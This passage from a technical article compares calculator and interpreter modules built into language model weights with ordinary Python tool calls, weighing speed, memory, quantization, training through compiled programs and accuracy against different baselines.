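Developers could also reduce the overhead of each call. In u1hcw9nx's thread, mobilejdral suggested building a WebAssembly interpreter into the software that runs the model, so that a call would take almost no time. Another commenter, hedgehog, made a better case for modules, arguing that servers save time by processing many texts together in batches, which frequent tool calls break up, particularly during training. Neither commenter gave measurements.

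Some modules, including Sah's circuit and those built by Rivadeneira Quintero's agent, write the answer directly, so the model doesn't have to write a request or wait for a reply. However, they add computation to every text, whether or not it contains a sum. On an Nvidia A100 graphics card, Granite took 34.3 milliseconds to read a 512-token prompt without the circuit and 53.1 milliseconds with a compact version of it. If one prompt in 20 contains a sum, the circuit adds about 376 milliseconds per sum. A tool call that took less time than this would be faster overall, even without counting any delay the circuit causes while the model writes.

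### Training through a compiled program

A compiled module's one advantage over an ordinary calculator is that gradients can pass through it. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) made a simple computer differentiable by replacing every value with probabilities for all possible values, and every either-or choice with a weighted mixture. Training adjusts only the controller that gives the computer commands, based on the error in the final contents of the computer's memory. This can adapt a compiled program to particular data, such as lists that tend to be ordered in a certain way.

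Saldyt and Kambhampati built on this machine and kept the compiled programs frozen while they trained Llama through it. Llama learned to do arithmetic perfectly without labels for the operands or the operation, which shows that the benefit is real in a simple case. However, it sorted badly, and training failed to converge with larger batches or a higher learning rate.

Freezing the programs seems important. Saldyt and Kambhampati cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2022) wrote a logical procedure into the weights of BERT, an older language model, and gradient descent immediately moved the weights away from it.

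Probabilities also make long programs less reliable. If each step keeps 99.9% of the probability on the right value and the losses multiply, the right value has 74% of the probability after 300 steps, a realistic length for the compiled sorting program. An ordinary calculator doesn't accumulate this loss because every step is exact.

The experiment includes no model trained to call a tool, so it does not show that training through a module works better than tool calling. Researchers also have other ways to train tool use from answers. OccamLLM learned which function to apply by trial and error, and gradients can be estimated for a tool that provides none, although the estimates may be noisy or require many examples. Saldyt and Kambhampati do not propose to replace ordinary tool use entirely. They suggest training with a lookup table and then swapping in a conventional calculator. The finished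 system would then use a tool, and the compiled module would serve only as a training aid.

The claim also came up in u1hcw9nx's thread, where readers quoted Percepta's post as saying that the whole process "remains differentiable". D-Machine answered that gradients are of little use without training data and a way to score partly correct outputs. mike_hearn asked why anyone would train through a Sudoku solver that already works. soerxpso suggested the more sensible use of keeping the program fixed and training the rest of the network to connect to it, which Saldyt and Kambhampati had already tried on a small scale.

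### Using the result within the same pass

A tool's result reaches the host as text, so the host can use it only in a later forward pass. A module in the middle layers could supply its result to the layers above it in the same pass. The host could then answer "yes" to "Is 478 + 325 more than 802?" without 803 appearing in the text.

No experiment on the systems described so far demonstrates this, not even with IGC, whose design would allow it.

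In a related test, Sah placed sums in the middle of a sentence. With the circuit, Granite gave the result and resumed the sentence in 98% of 50 cases, compared with 26% without it. A LoRA trained on 12,800 arithmetic examples never continued the sentence. Resuming the sentence is useful, but the result still passes through the text, as it would with a calculator.

### One file without outside software

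A model that contains its own calculator can work where users cannot or do not want to run extra programs. bsenftner argued in u1hcw9nx's thread that it would also be more secure, because an attacker can corrupt an outside tool. Oranguru thought the improvement would be small, since attackers could still hide instructions in the text the model reads. An outside calculator that accepts only numbers and operation signs would also avoid most of the risks of running arbitrary code.

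Qwenputer and LM² still depend on outside programs to control their added layers. Sah's circuit can run as an ordinary checkpoint, but this doubles Granite's GPU memory use from 6.8 to 13.6 GiB. The compact version needs only 7.9 GiB but loses part of the advantage of a self-contained file, because it requires special software to run the circuit beside the host's original weights.

A user can also break the circuit by accident when compressing the model's weights to eight or four bits, which people often do to fit a model on a smaller machine. When Sah compressed the circuit's weights along with Granite's, the circuit's calculations failed. They worked when Sah compressed only Granite's original weights and kept the circuit in 32-bit form, which reduced the total to 4.6 GiB with four-bit weights. Compression does not affect an outside calculator, though it may make the host model worse at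 writing requests to it.

### Steps that people can inspect

Tzamos calls tool use "opaque" because the model receives only a result, and in-model execution "transparent" because every step appears in the trace. But a person can read the Python command, and an ordinary interpreter can also record every step. In u1hcw9nx's thread, maytc suggested that a model might change its approach halfway through its own calculation. This would require a host model that reads the trace as it grows, which Percepta's demonstrations do not include.

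Compiled adders usually produce no trace. Their intermediate values are in the activations, and a researcher needs a description of the module's layout to find them. A calculator is also easier to corrupt on purpose than a compiled module, since one line of code can make 7 + 5 return 13. Being able to inspect a compiled module is an advantage over an ordinary trained network, which nobody designed and few people can read, but not over a calculator.

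### Costs side by side

The costs are hard to put on one scale because the systems do different amounts of work per token. These figures cover an ordinary Python call and two in-weights systems at opposite ends of the range:

| | Python call | Sah's circuit in Granite | Percepta's interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory added | None in the model | 1.1 GiB, or 6.7 GiB as an ordinary checkpoint | A separate seven-layer network, plus a growing trace |
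| Tokens | The request and the result | Only the result | The program, then up to five per instruction |
| Time | One overhead per call | 19 ms more for every 512-token prompt | About 1 second per 6,000 instructions |
| Range | Any Python program | Sums and differences of six-digit numbers, products of up to seven digits | Compiled C programs |

Turkcan notes that Loom's memory use stays constant, while that of Percepta's machine grows with execution time. A run of a million instructions on Percepta's machine can require storing five million tokens, whereas a Python call adds only the command and its result to the host's text.

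Sah's circuit uses few resources partly because it does so little. It cannot divide, and it does not respond to decimals, parentheses, numbers with commas or chains such as 3 + 5 + 7. These limits help prevent false responses. Neither this circuit nor a similar one for logic problems responded to any of 11,134 texts outside its task. But the host model would still need a calculator for division or prices, and with one available it would hardly need the circuit.

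### How the baseline changes the verdict

Sah is one of the few builders to test a graft against both possible baselines. On 1,200 arithmetic problems, Granite scored 15.7% alone and 97.1% with the circuit. With a script that recognizes the problem and has Python insert the answer, it scored 100% without any added weights. The circuit therefore gains 81 points on the bare host and loses 3 to the script. Other systems show much the same pattern:

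| System and test | Host alone | With module | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sah's circuit, arithmetic | 15.7% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Qwenputer, three question sets combined | 72.5% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| OccamLLM 8B, nine kinds of calculation | 14.0% | 100% | 99.8% (GPT-4o as host) |
| Neural Comprehension, word problems | 12% | 17% | 15% |

In the first three rows, the module improves a lot on the host alone but barely improves on Python. The lead in the last row rests on only nine answers.

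Both baselines are legitimate, but for different purposes. To find out whether new neurons compute something the host could not, a researcher needs to test the host without a calculator, along with good prompts and a format control, because a calculator would solve the problems anyway and hide the effect. Someone deciding whether to use the module should compare it with the host plus a calculator, because that is the alternative. So Sah's circuit can add a capability to Granite and still be of no use to someone who already runs Granite with Python.

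The script is an unusually strong baseline because it receives the problem as a ready-made expression and always runs the calculation. Models that have to choose when to call a calculator are less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, skipped calls and made copying mistakes. A module that switches on automatically could do better here, and could also help very small host models that can't write valid requests.

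Word problems would be the best test of this advantage, because the host has to recognize for itself what to calculate. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, Sah's circuits added 13 correct answers in Granite and 10 in Qwen3.5-4B, but the main comparison lists no word-problem score for the script. The numbers in GSM8K are also mostly too small to need a calculator. A better experiment would use word problems with large numbers and test the same host with a tool it can call, with the script and with the module. It would measure correct answers and total time, including the time taken to generate tool requests. If the module solved problems on which the host failed to call its calculator and the script found no expression to complete, it would have an advantage over both.
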